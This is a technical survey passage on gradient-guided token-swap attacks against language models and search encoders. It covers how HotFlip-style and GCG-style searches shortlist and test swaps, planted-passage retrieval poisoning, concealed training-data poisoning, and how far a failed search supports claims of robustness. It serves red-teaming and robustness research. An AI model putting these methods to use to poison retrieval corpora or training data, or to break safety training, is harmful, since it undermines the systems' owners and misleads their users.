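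Another possible explanation is that glitch tokens cluster in the embedding space, which an earlier detection method described by Wu and colleagues relies on. If they do, a search that has found one glitch token will find more by staying close to it, even if the scores are useless. Widening the neighbourhood would then reduce the number found for reasons unrelated to the gradient. The search also worked well when it tested only the highest-scored neighbour at each step, but that result fits both explanations. Choosing randomly among the same 32 neighbours would show how much the scores contribute. So would computing exact values for all 32, which takes only 32 forward passes.

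### Rank correlations outside text

Genetic sequences allow a more direct comparison. RNA has only four letters, so a sequence of length $L$ has three possible swaps at each position, or $3L$ in total. *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture* computed the exact effects of these swaps on models that predict whether an RNA sequence codes for a protein. It then measured, for each sequence, the correlation between the exact effects and several gradient-based estimates.

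One of their estimates averages the gradient over several points, starting at the original sequence and moving towards a sequence made of a single repeated letter. This addresses the source of the linearisation error, which is relying only on the slope at the start. But the path changes every position at once, so the average isn't the exact slope for any single swap. The researchers also had to choose how far along the path to go, which they did by testing different distances on 412 sequences.

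They found that the quality of the approximation depended on the complexity of the model. They measured quality with Pearson correlations, which depend on the sizes of the effects as well as their order, and they did not use text models. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that gradient ranking will be as accurate on one network as it was on another.

### Current models

None of these studies covers a current frontier model. The measurements with exact results come from encoders and classifiers the size of BERT-base and from Gemma 2 2B. The glitch-token search included somewhat larger models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, but it measured how many glitch tokens were found and didn't compare the full ranking with exact values.

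Researchers still use the score on newer systems without this evidence. In their August 2026 paper, Jung and colleagues cite the Taylor expansion to justify ranking candidates by gradient, but the expansion doesn't show how well the score ranks distant tokens on a particular model.

It isn't clear whether the results would be better or worse on larger models. With a larger vocabulary, more swaps could reach the top because the gradient overestimates their effect, but more swaps may also be nearly as good as the best. Li and colleagues found that gradient-guided attacks tended to be less successful against more advanced search encoders. This could be because the gradient ranks swaps less accurately on those encoders, or because fewer swaps damage them.

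Outside researchers could run an exhaustive test on large models with published parameters. With a vocabulary the size of Qwen3.5-0.8B's, testing every swap at 200 positions would require about 50 million forward passes, and each pass through a large model takes far more computation than one through BERT.

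## Shortlists, exact evaluation and better scores

Many searches use first-order scores only to shortlist swaps for testing. They run the model on every shortlisted swap and choose the one with the best exact loss change. Such a search can succeed with a poor ranking, because a good swap only has to be somewhere on the shortlist.

### Exact tests of the shortlist

In their attack on machine translation systems, Wallace, Stern and Song test 50 tokens per position because the linear approximation is imperfect. They describe testing at least 10 as critical for strong results. For a 30-token sentence, testing 50 tokens per position takes 1,500 forward passes per step, while testing BERT's whole vocabulary at every position would take about 916,000.

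*Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) also tests 50 tokens per position. It studies texts that cause a model to make a particular mistake when added to its training data. The loss measures how close the model comes to that mistake after one simulated training step. Computing this loss for each swap removes the linearisation error, but the loss itself only approximates the attacker's goal, because real training takes many steps. The paper therefore evaluates the finished texts by training new models on them.

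Recent work keeps the exact test as the last stage. Jung and colleagues first filter out the least readable candidates, then run the exact test on the rest.

Ebrahimi and colleagues, and Ma and colleagues, instead choose each swap using only the estimates. The Gaussian model from the discussion of selection effects shows how much smaller the reduction in the loss can be as a result. Assume again that scores and exact changes have a correlation of 0.3 over the 30,521 possible replacements at one position in BERT. The table gives the average reduction in the loss from the best swap tested, in standard deviations of the exact reductions.

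| Number of swaps tested | Swaps with the best scores | Random swaps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 150 | 3.4 | 2.6 |

The best swap in the vocabulary would reduce the loss by 4.1. Testing the ten top-ranked swaps and making the best one reduces the loss more than twice as much as making the top-ranked swap untested. Testing 150 achieves 83% of the best possible reduction with 0.5% of the forward passes needed to test every swap. Even the best of ten random swaps beats the untested top-ranked swap, though finding it takes a few forward passes' more compute than one gradient. All these gains would be smaller later in a search, when most swaps raise the loss.

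An attacker who computes a new gradient after each swap also learns that swap's exact effect, because computing the gradient starts with a forward pass on the new text. The attacker can therefore detect and undo a harmful swap without a separate test, but learns the exact effect of only one swap per gradient.

### How long the shortlist should be

Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the shortlisted swaps improve the loss. If the attacker tests $n$ of them and their results are independent, the probability of finding at least one improvement is

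$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

| Share of swaps that improve the loss | 30 tests | 150 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 45% | 95% |
| 0.2% | 6% | 26% |

A shortlist of 30 is long enough at the start of a search if a fifth of its swaps help. If that share later falls to 0.2%, the attacker needs to test about 1,500 swaps for a 95% chance of finding an improvement.

Tokens with similar embeddings tend to have similar scores and effects, so candidates on a real shortlist often succeed or fail together. In the extreme case where 150 candidates form 30 groups of five and all five in each group have the same result, testing all 150 is no better than testing 30 independent candidates. At $p$ = 2%, the chance of finding at least one improvement is then 45%, compared with 95% if all 150 were independent.

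Repeating a failed step with the same shortlist doesn't help, because the text hasn't changed and so the gradient and the exact losses are the same. The search can instead draw candidates at random from a larger pool of well-ranked tokens, as the gradient-guided search in *ADAPT* does. A second attempt at the same position then tests mostly different swaps. Random drawing loses little if the order within the pool is nearly uninformative, but it may miss the exceptionally good swaps that sometimes appear at the top.

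### Good swaps that never reach the shortlist

Exact tests can correct scores that are too favourable, and a bad swap on the shortlist uses only one forward pass, but they can't recover a good swap whose score keeps it off the shortlist. In the four-candidate example, $d$ achieves the largest reduction but has the worst score. A shortlist of three therefore contains $a$, $b$ and $c$, and exact testing selects $b$.

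A search that misses a swap at one step may find it later. Every accepted swap changes the text and therefore the gradient, so a token ranked 10,000th at one step may reach the shortlist at another. This is less likely if the gradient underestimates the token in many different texts, as may be the case for the punctuation and formatting tokens that *ADAPT* found at the bottom of the ranking.

A search can fail even when its shortlists are good. A greedy search always makes the best swap it finds, so it may reach a text that no single swap can improve, although two swaps together would. Testing the whole vocabulary at that point wouldn't help. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins ran the gradient-guided search several times from each starting prompt and compared the highest and lowest final activations. The median gap was 20% of the feature's highest activation in ordinary text. The runs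 differed only in their random choices, so those choices affected the results considerably.

### One position or many

An attacker who can test 150 swaps per step can try them all at one position or spread them over the text. Spreading them takes little extra work, because one backward pass computes the gradient at every position.

Su and colleagues compared three ways of choosing 150 candidates for a 30-token passage: the 150 top-ranked tokens at one random position, the five top-ranked tokens at each of the 30 positions, and 150 random tokens. Across 400 passages with the Contriever search encoder, the best candidate overall came from the five-per-position set more than 85% of the time and from the single-position set less than 13% of the time. With two other encoders, Contriever-MS and ANCE, the five-per-position set contained the best candidate more than 92% of the time.

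The comparison covered at most 450 of the passage's roughly 916,000 possible swaps, so these percentages don't measure recall over the whole vocabulary. A better swap may have been outside all three sets. Su and colleagues judged the candidates by how many validation queries each one fooled, and the best swap by that measure can differ from the best swap by the loss.

Spreading out may have an advantage because some positions offer many more improvements than others. Suppose that only three of the 30 positions have useful swaps, and that 20% of the shortlisted tokens at those three lower the loss. The average share is then 2%, as in the earlier calculation. A single-position shortlist has at most a 10% chance of containing an improvement, however long it is, because the search picks a useful position only one time in ten. A spread-out shortlist always includes 15 candidates from the useful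 positions, so its chance of containing an improvement is 96%.

Concentrating on one position can still be better if the useful tokens there have middling ranks. A shortlist of five candidates per position would miss a token ranked 40th, while the single-position shortlist would include it if the search had picked the right position.

Su and colleagues reduce this problem by moving down the ranking after each failure. If none of the five top-ranked tokens at any position improves the passage, the next step tests those ranked sixth to tenth, and so on until a swap improves it. After six failed steps, the search has covered the top 30 tokens at every position.

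The single-position search picks positions at random, so it can return to one where it has just failed to find a helpful swap. On average, 30 random picks from 30 positions cover only about 19 different ones, and covering all 30 takes about 120 picks. If no shortlisted swap at any position helps, the search repeats the same tests until it reaches its step limit.

The better candidate sets clearly improved complete searches on only one of five encoders, ANCE, where the success rate of one planted passage rose from 65.7% to 80.9% on Natural Questions and from 76.2% to 93.6% on MS MARCO. On the other four encoders, the change ranged from −0.6 to +5.0 percentage points, always less than the standard deviation between runs of the spread-out search. With ten planted passages instead of one, the single-position search did better than the spread-out search in four of ten comparisons, although each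 average came from only two runs.

One likely reason is that a search has many chances to find good swaps. In 2,000 steps, the single-position search visits each position about 67 times, so missing the best swap at one step may not matter much by the end.

### Averaging gradients over several tokens

The ordinary score depends entirely on the slope at the current token, which may be unusually flat or steep. Erik Jones and colleagues, in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, published in 2023, average the gradients over several substituted tokens instead. Let $w_1, \dots, w_m$ be tokens that the attacker places at position $i$ one at a time, and let $g_i(w_j)$ be the gradient there with $w_j$ in place. The averaged score is

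$$\bar s(v) = e_v^\top \left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} g_i(w_j)\right)$$

This follows from making a linear estimate of the loss at $e_v$ from each substituted token and averaging the estimates. The remaining terms are the same for every $v$, so they don't affect the ranking at that position, but comparing candidates at different positions would require them.

The four-candidate example shows what averaging can and can't correct. The gradients at $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are $(4, -1)$, $(0, -2)$, $(-2, -2)$ and $(-2, 3)$, and their average is $(0, -0.5)$.

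| Candidate | Exact loss change | Ordinary score | Averaged score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | $+3$ | $-6$ | $0$ |
| $b$ | $-2.5$ | $-3$ | $-0.5$ |
| $c$ | $-1.5$ | $-1$ | $-0.5$ |
| $d$ | $-4$ | $+4$ | $+2$ |

Averaging the gradients moves $a$ from first place to third, behind $b$ and $c$, so the top-ranked swap no longer raises the loss. But $d$, the best swap, still ranks last. The curvature in this example is the same everywhere, so averaging the gradients gives the same result as taking one gradient at the average of the four embeddings. The estimates are therefore most accurate for tokens near that average, and $d$ is far from it.

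In a real model, averaging could also reduce the effect of irregular behaviour near one token, since different tokens are unlikely to share the same irregularity. Xu and colleagues' result with BERT's mask token supports the idea that the current token can be a bad place to take the gradient, but their method uses only one gradient per position, so it doesn't test averaging.

Every substituted token needs its own forward and backward pass. Thirty additional gradients take about as much compute as 60 to 90 forward passes, which the attacker could instead use to test more candidates. In the Gaussian model, increasing the shortlist from 150 to 240 raises the expected gain from 3.4 to 3.5. Averaging gradients would have to raise the correlation from 0.3 to about 0.35 to do as well with 150 candidates. Each extra pass also gives the exact loss for the substituted token, so the added compute is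 only partly overhead.

### Restricting swaps to nearby tokens

One way to limit the error that grows with distance is to consider only tokens close to the current one. Wu and colleagues do this in their search for glitch tokens. They argue that other methods have to test many candidates to compensate for inaccurate estimates for distant tokens.

Wu and colleagues' search did worse without the restriction, but this may be because glitch tokens cluster in the embedding space. The search normally starts from the token with the shortest embedding, because such tokens are often glitch tokens. Random starting tokens led to similar results on most of the ten models, so the search doesn't need to begin inside a cluster, but it could still reach one by chance and stay there.

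A strict limit treats a token just inside it and one just outside it very differently. The attacker can avoid this by adding the bound on the linearisation error to the score:

$$s(i, v) + \frac{M}{2}\|e_v - e_u\|^2$$

This is the highest loss change the bound allows, so choosing the token with the lowest value gives the best guarantee. That choice is also equivalent to taking a gradient step of size $1/M$ and rounding to the nearest token, the approach that converged more slowly in the 2019 work on triggers. In the four-candidate example, the values are $+3$ for $a$, $-1$ for $b$, $0$ for $c$ and $+20$ for $d$. The attacker would choose $b$, which is guaranteed to lower the loss by at least 1 and in fact lowers it by 2.5.

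But the ordinary score already rules out $d$, and the penalty makes its score even worse. With exact tests, a distant token with an exaggerated score wastes only one forward pass, so the attacker has less reason to avoid distant tokens, and excluding them could miss a large improvement.

### Adding curvature

The most direct correction adds an estimate of the curvature term that the linear score leaves out:

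$$s_2(i, v) = \delta^\top g_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H_{ii}\,\delta$$

where $\delta$ is again $e_v - e_u$ and $H_{ii}$ is the Hessian at the current token. In the four-candidate example, this gives the exact loss change for every candidate, because the loss has no derivatives beyond the second.

In BERT, $H_{ii}$ is a 768 × 768 matrix for each position. A program can multiply it by one vector without computing the whole matrix, but that takes several times as much compute as a forward pass. Building the whole matrix requires 768 of these products. If each takes as much compute as six forward passes, the total is about 4,600 forward passes, enough to test 15% of the vocabulary at that position exactly. Correcting only the scores of a shortlist is even less worthwhile, because each candidate's product takes more compute than testing that swap exactly.

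Curvature at the current token can also be a poor guide to the rest of the line, as the earlier example of saturated attention shows. The table gives the change in a token's attention weight when a swap adds 9 to $z$, which measures how well the token's key matches the query.

| $z$ at the current token | Linear estimate | Estimate with curvature | Exact change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-6$ | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.95 |
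| $-2$ | 0.94 | 4.18 | 0.88 |
| $0$ | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.50 |

Starting from $-6$, the correction is in the right direction but much too small. Starting from $-2$, it turns a good estimate into one nearly five times too large. Starting from 0, it changes nothing, because the curve's second derivative is zero there. The correction grows with the square of the distance, so it can dominate the scores of the most distant tokens.

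Wallace, Zhao and colleagues' paper uses the term "second-order gradient" for a gradient that passes through the simulated training step, which itself uses a gradient. The score they calculate from it is still linear in the new token's embedding.

A cheaper approach is to compute an early part of the model exactly and linearise only the rest. Kramár and colleagues did this for attention in attribution patching, and BERT's first normalisation layer would allow something similar for token swaps. Let $N(e)$ be the normalised vector that BERT passes to its first block when the token embedding is $e$, and let $h_i$ be the gradient with respect to that vector. The score becomes

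$$\big(N(e_v) - N(e_u)\big)^\top h_i$$

Normalising every token's vector takes little compute compared with a forward pass. Scoring with the normalised vectors removes the error from the first normalisation layer, including the exaggerated scores of tokens with long embeddings, but leaves the errors from all later layers. It is unclear whether this would improve the ranking noticeably, since normalisation at the input may cause only a small part of the error.

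### Candidates from the model's own predictions

A search can also find some candidates without the gradient. A language model's forward pass produces a probability for every next token at each position, and an attacker can shortlist the likely ones. A token can reach the shortlist this way even if its first-order score is misleading, whatever the cause of the error.

In each round, the method that gives *ADAPT* its name takes candidates from either the gradient or the model's predictions, with equal probability. Gradient candidates come from the 512 top-ranked tokens. Rounds that use the model's predictions don't need a backward pass, so the method uses the saved compute to test changes to 20 prompts instead of 10.

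On the 486 features of Gemma 2 2B, this method reached a higher activation than the gradient-guided search in 70.4% of cases and than the gradient-free beam search in 84.0%. Its results also varied less across the model's layers, while the gradient-guided search did relatively badly in the later ones.

Mixing the two kinds of candidates may explain only part of this advantage. The method also builds its starting prompts with a beam search and keeps separate groups of prompts so that no single group takes over. The starting prompt matters by itself. In the repeated runs of the gradient-guided search, starting from a prompt written by a language model gave a better result than starting from random tokens in 62% of comparisons. Isolating the effect of mixing would require running the full method with gradient candidates alone.

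Mixing the two kinds of candidates may not be enough. In the same comparison, an extended version of Thompson and colleagues' search also used both gradient candidates and predicted tokens, along with insertions and deletions, but it beat the plain gradient-guided search on only 36.8% of the features. Cardoso and colleagues attribute this to the way it selects prompts, which tends to fill its population with minor variations of one prompt.

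The model's predictions favour tokens that are likely after the preceding text, regardless of their effect on the loss. A rare token that strongly activates a feature may have a tiny predicted probability but a good first-order score, so replacing the gradient entirely with these predictions would miss some of the swaps that the gradient finds.

### How exact the gradient has to be

An inaccurate gradient does less harm when the attacker uses exact tests to choose between the candidates. Suppose an approximate gradient gives scores that correlate at 0.5 with the ordinary first-order scores. If the additional errors are unrelated to the exact loss changes, the correlation between scores and exact changes falls from 0.3 to 0.15. In the Gaussian model, this halves the gain from making the top-ranked swap unchecked, from 1.2 to 0.6, but reduces the gain from testing the top 150 by only about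 a tenth, from 3.4 to 3.1.

Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) found in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* that predicted gradients worked about as well as exact ones for proposing swaps when the final swap was chosen by exact loss. They did not test random proposals with the same final selection step.

That baseline matters because exact tests can produce much of the gain by themselves. In the Gaussian model, the best of 150 random swaps achieves a reduction of 2.6. Two gradients can therefore give similar results because both rank swaps well or because the choice of candidates makes little difference. The choice clearly mattered in Su and colleagues' experiments, where random proposals needed a much longer shortlist to do as well as the gradient's proposals.

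## What a failed search says about robustness

Researchers often test a model by attacking it, and take a failed attack as evidence that the model is robust. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. A gradient-guided search looked for a harmful input, meaning one that makes the model fail in a specified way.
2. The search found none.
3. If a harmful input existed, the search would probably have found it.
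4. Therefore the model probably has no harmful inputs of the kind searched for.

People usually leave out the claim that the search would have found a harmful input, although the conclusion depends on it. Call the probability of finding one, if any exists, the detection rate $d$. Suppose that before the test the model is equally likely to have a harmful input or not. After a failed search, the probability that one exists is

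$$\frac{1 - d}{2 - d}$$

A detection rate of 90% lowers this probability from 50% to 9%. A detection rate of zero leaves it at 50%.

### Tests with known solutions

Measuring the detection rate requires cases where a harmful input is known to exist. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) created such cases for image classifiers in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. They kept every layer except the last and trained a new last layer to separate slightly altered copies of an image from copies altered by the maximum permitted amount. Each maximally altered copy then counts as a harmful input, so a search that finds none is too weak.

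Zimmermann and colleagues applied this test to the attacks used to evaluate 13 published defences, and 11 of the evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences with stronger attacks, and Zimmermann and colleagues showed that the other two could also be broken. An evaluation that fails the test is not evidence that a model is robust, but the failure doesn't prove that the model is vulnerable.

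In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) built a similar test for text, using GPT-2. They started with short Wikipedia passages that GPT-2 nearly always continues the same way. For instance, it almost always follows "Barack" with "Obama", but putting "The first name [" before "Barack" would probably make it produce a closing bracket instead. They ran the model with every possible preceding text of a given length, or with a million random ones if there were too many, and chose the rarest continuation as the target. The attack then had to find a preceding text that produced this target.

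The two methods tested were ARCA and GBDA. ARCA, the search by Erik Jones and colleagues, averages gradients over several substituted tokens, while GBDA optimises a Gumbel-softmax mixture of tokens. The table gives the percentage of cases each method solved, averaged over eight sets of cases. Each method could change either as many tokens as the brute-force search or a multiple of that number.

| Tokens the method could change | Solved by ARCA | Solved by GBDA |
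|---|---|---|
| As many as the brute-force search | 11.1 | 3.1 |
| Twice as many | 14.6 | 6.2 |
| Five times as many | 25.8 | 8.8 |
| Ten times as many | 30.6 | 9.5 |

If a search has a detection rate of 11.1%, its failure lowers the probability that a harmful input exists only from 50% to 47%. Random guessing could match that detection rate. Carlini and colleagues chose targets with a probability of one in a million. If one in a million preceding texts produces the target, testing about 118,000 random texts gives an 11.1% chance of success. Those tests would take about two minutes at 1,000 forward passes a second.

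The test measures whole searches, so a search could have failed because the gradient ranked swaps badly or because it got stuck in a text that no single swap could improve. The test was also harder than the tasks these methods were designed for, because the fixed passage separated the attacker's tokens from the output.

These figures describe the methods available in mid-2023. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search might succeed against models with safety training, and GCG did so later that year. That success doesn't establish GCG's detection rate on the GPT-2 cases. The hybrid method in *ADAPT* outperformed GCG on most features of Gemma 2 2B, so GCG isn't the strongest possible search.

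### Detection rates differ between models

In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) compared HotFlip with exhaustive testing on small classifiers. They allowed up to three changes in a film review and up to two in a news item. Each change either swapped a word for a synonym or introduced a typo by replacing a character with its neighbour on the keyboard.

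The first three columns of figures give the percentage of texts that each classifier labelled correctly. The last column, calculated from them, gives the share of breakable texts that HotFlip broke.

| Task and training | Unaltered text | After HotFlip | After exhaustive testing | Breakable texts found by HotFlip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews with typos, ordinary training | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 | 62% |
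| Reviews with typos, trained against HotFlip | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 | 8% |
| Reviews with synonyms, ordinary training | 84.8 | 71.3 | 69.8 | 90% |
| Reviews with synonyms, trained against HotFlip | 85.0 | 76.8 | 74.6 | 79% |
| News with typos, ordinary training | 89.5 | 75.4 | 65.1 | 58% |
| News with typos, trained against HotFlip | 90.5 | 85.5 | 81.6 | 56% |

Training against HotFlip made the review classifier somewhat more robust to typos, but far less than HotFlip's results suggest. HotFlip's detection rate fell from 62% to 8% after this training, so a rate measured on one model may not apply to another, especially one trained to withstand the same search. In one review, HotFlip missed that changing "seen" to "sern" reversed the classifier's prediction.

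These networks were shallow, and the allowed changes were tightly restricted. The gradient-ordered search by Xu and colleagues found most of the successful single swaps on BERT classifiers.

### Repeated runs and other searches

A search can also fail by chance, as the repeated runs in *ADAPT* showed. The median gap between runs was 0.20 of the feature's highest activation in the dataset. *ADAPT* used three runs per starting prompt on 50 features, most of them difficult, so runs on easier features may agree more closely.

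If the final activations are normally distributed, a range of 0.20 across three runs implies a standard deviation of about 0.12. The best of ten runs would then exceed the average run by nearly 0.2. A tester who counts an activation of 0.9 as harmful could see one run end at 0.8 and another at 1.0 on the same model.

The text with the highest activation in the dataset is a known solution. If a search ends with a lower activation, it has failed to find a better text that exists. The exception is when that text is too long for the search, which used prompts of only about ten tokens.

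Repeating a search doesn't help with inputs it consistently misses. In the same study's comparison of complete searches, the gradient-free beam search found a stronger text than the gradient-guided search on 43.6% of the features. The two searches also tended to fail on different features.

Two failed searches are stronger evidence of robustness than one, unless both searches always miss the same harmful inputs. If each search misses 40% of the harmful inputs and their failures are independent, both miss only 16%.

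### Sturdier encoders or a less informative gradient

Li and colleagues found lower success rates against newer, more advanced search encoders. Those encoders may be more robust, or the gradient may rank useful swaps too low. When the researchers reran the original code with 50 planted passages on Natural Questions, at least one of those passages appeared in the first 20 results for 99.2% of queries with Contriever, but for only 7.0% with the version of DPR trained on that collection. DPR is older than Contriever, so age alone doesn't explain the difference. HotFlip remained effective against Dragon+, a newer encoder, when it could use training queries, but had little effect without them.

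Li and colleagues offer evidence that seems to suggest some encoders are sturdier than others, but it covers only the passages that the search found. An inner product grows with the length of the passage's vector, so a passage with a very long vector can score highly for many queries. On a collection of arguments, the vectors of the passages planted for Contriever had an average length of 8.51, compared with 1.69 for normal passages. For Dragon+ the figures were 70.87 and 65.65. Passages with much longer vectors may also exist for Dragon+, and a search with an uninformative gradient would miss them.

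A gradient can become less informative without the model becoming more robust. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) combined BERT classifiers with a small network that barely affected the predictions but had large, misleading gradients. The combined sentiment classifier's predictions matched the original's on 99% of reviews. A gradient-based measure of importance ranked the first token highest in 99.5% of reviews for the combined classifier, compared with 8.3% for the original, and HotFlip rarely changed the words that mattered.

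Wang and colleagues built this mismatch deliberately, so their result shows that a gradient can be misleading, but not that newer encoders have misleading gradients. Because they measured agreement between the two classifiers on ordinary reviews, some swaps that succeed against one may fail against the other.

Several experiments could help separate the explanations:

- **Exact ranking.** Researchers could run the full-vocabulary test described earlier on each encoder. If the best swaps rank much lower on the encoder that resists HotFlip, its gradient is less informative.
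- **Exhaustive continuation.** Where the gradient search stops improving, they could test every remaining single swap. Finding a better one would show that the shortlist had missed it. Finding none would leave open whether several swaps together would help.
- **A known solution.** They could take a passage that already succeeds, replace a few of its tokens, and check whether the search can repair it.
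- **A larger budget.** Li and colleagues ran their search for up to 20,000 steps against Contriever-MS, four times the usual limit, and found that more steps generally raised the success rate. A low rate may partly mean that the search stopped too early.

Su and colleagues' random candidates also mostly failed against DPR. This is consistent with DPR being a more robust encoder, but 150 candidates per step may be too few to find the rare swaps that work.

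### The bound from continuous inputs

The relaxation offers a way to prove robustness without relying on a search. Let $C$ be a set of continuous inputs that includes the embedding of every permitted token. For one position,

$$\min_{z \in C} \tilde L(z) \le \min_v \tilde L(e_v)$$

The lowest loss over $C$ can't exceed the lowest loss over real tokens, because those tokens are among the points in $C$. If an attack succeeds only when the loss falls below a threshold, and the lowest loss over $C$ is above it, no permitted swap can succeed. The same argument applies to several positions together.

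How useful the bound is depends on $C$. In the four-candidate example, the best token has a loss of 2.

| Inputs allowed | Lowest loss |
|---|---|
| The four candidates | 2 |
| All weighted averages of the candidates and the current token | 2 |
| The smallest upright rectangle containing them | 1 |
| The whole plane | no lower limit |

With a threshold of 1.5, we can prove that no swap succeeds by checking the weighted averages. Checking the rectangle doesn't settle whether a swap succeeds, and checking the whole plane gives no information about the tokens.

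This proof needs a guaranteed lower limit on the loss, which gradient descent can't provide because the lowest point it finds may not be the lowest in $C$. Huang and colleagues calculated such a limit with interval bound propagation, which tracks the highest and lowest values each unit in a network could take. If the correct class still has the highest score in the worst case, no permitted change can alter the label. The calculation takes two forward passes, while testing every combination of up to three typos in a review can take more than 1.4 million.

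This worked well on shallow networks trained to have tight bounds. The resulting review classifier labelled 73.1% of reviews correctly after exhaustive testing with typos. However, its accuracy on unaltered reviews was 74.2%, compared with 79.8% after ordinary training. On networks without this training, the bounds were usually too loose to prove anything. One likely reason is that the embeddings of permitted replacements can be far apart, which makes $C$ large. Embeddings that place synonyms closer together allowed more proofs. Huang and colleagues expect the bounds to loosen as networks get deeper. Allowing any token in the vocabulary as a replacement would enlarge $C$ further.

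Even an exact continuous minimum would often be too low to help, because continuous changes are much more powerful than token swaps. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, compared the two on the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million parameters. Freely adjusting the vector at one input position, just after the embedding lookup, could dictate about 24 output tokens. Dictating one output token with token swaps took about eight input tokens, so the continuous attack was roughly 200 times as powerful per position.

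A poor gradient ranking can't explain that gap, because Fort tested every token in the vocabulary at each position in turn. The search was greedy, though, so it may have missed better combinations of tokens. Fort attributes most of the gap to how much the attacker can control. Choosing one of 50,304 tokens gives the attacker about 16 bits, while setting 512 numbers of 16 bits each gives 8,192. His continuous changes also had no size limit, and restricting them to weighted averages of real embeddings would probably make them weaker.

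A model can therefore have a very low continuous minimum and still resist every token swap.

### What an attacker can do

A failed search can reasonably be used as evidence of what an attacker with the same method and compute can do. That may be enough if real attackers have no better method and no more compute. The claim is easier to check if the tester reports the number of runs, the number of steps and how often the search finds known solutions.

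A comparison between two models may not hold if attackers change their method. Under HotFlip, the review classifier trained against HotFlip got 74.9% of reviews right, slightly more than the 73.1% for the classifier trained to have tight bounds. When the same typos were tested exhaustively, the HotFlip-trained classifier fell to 25.8%, while the other stayed at 73.1%.
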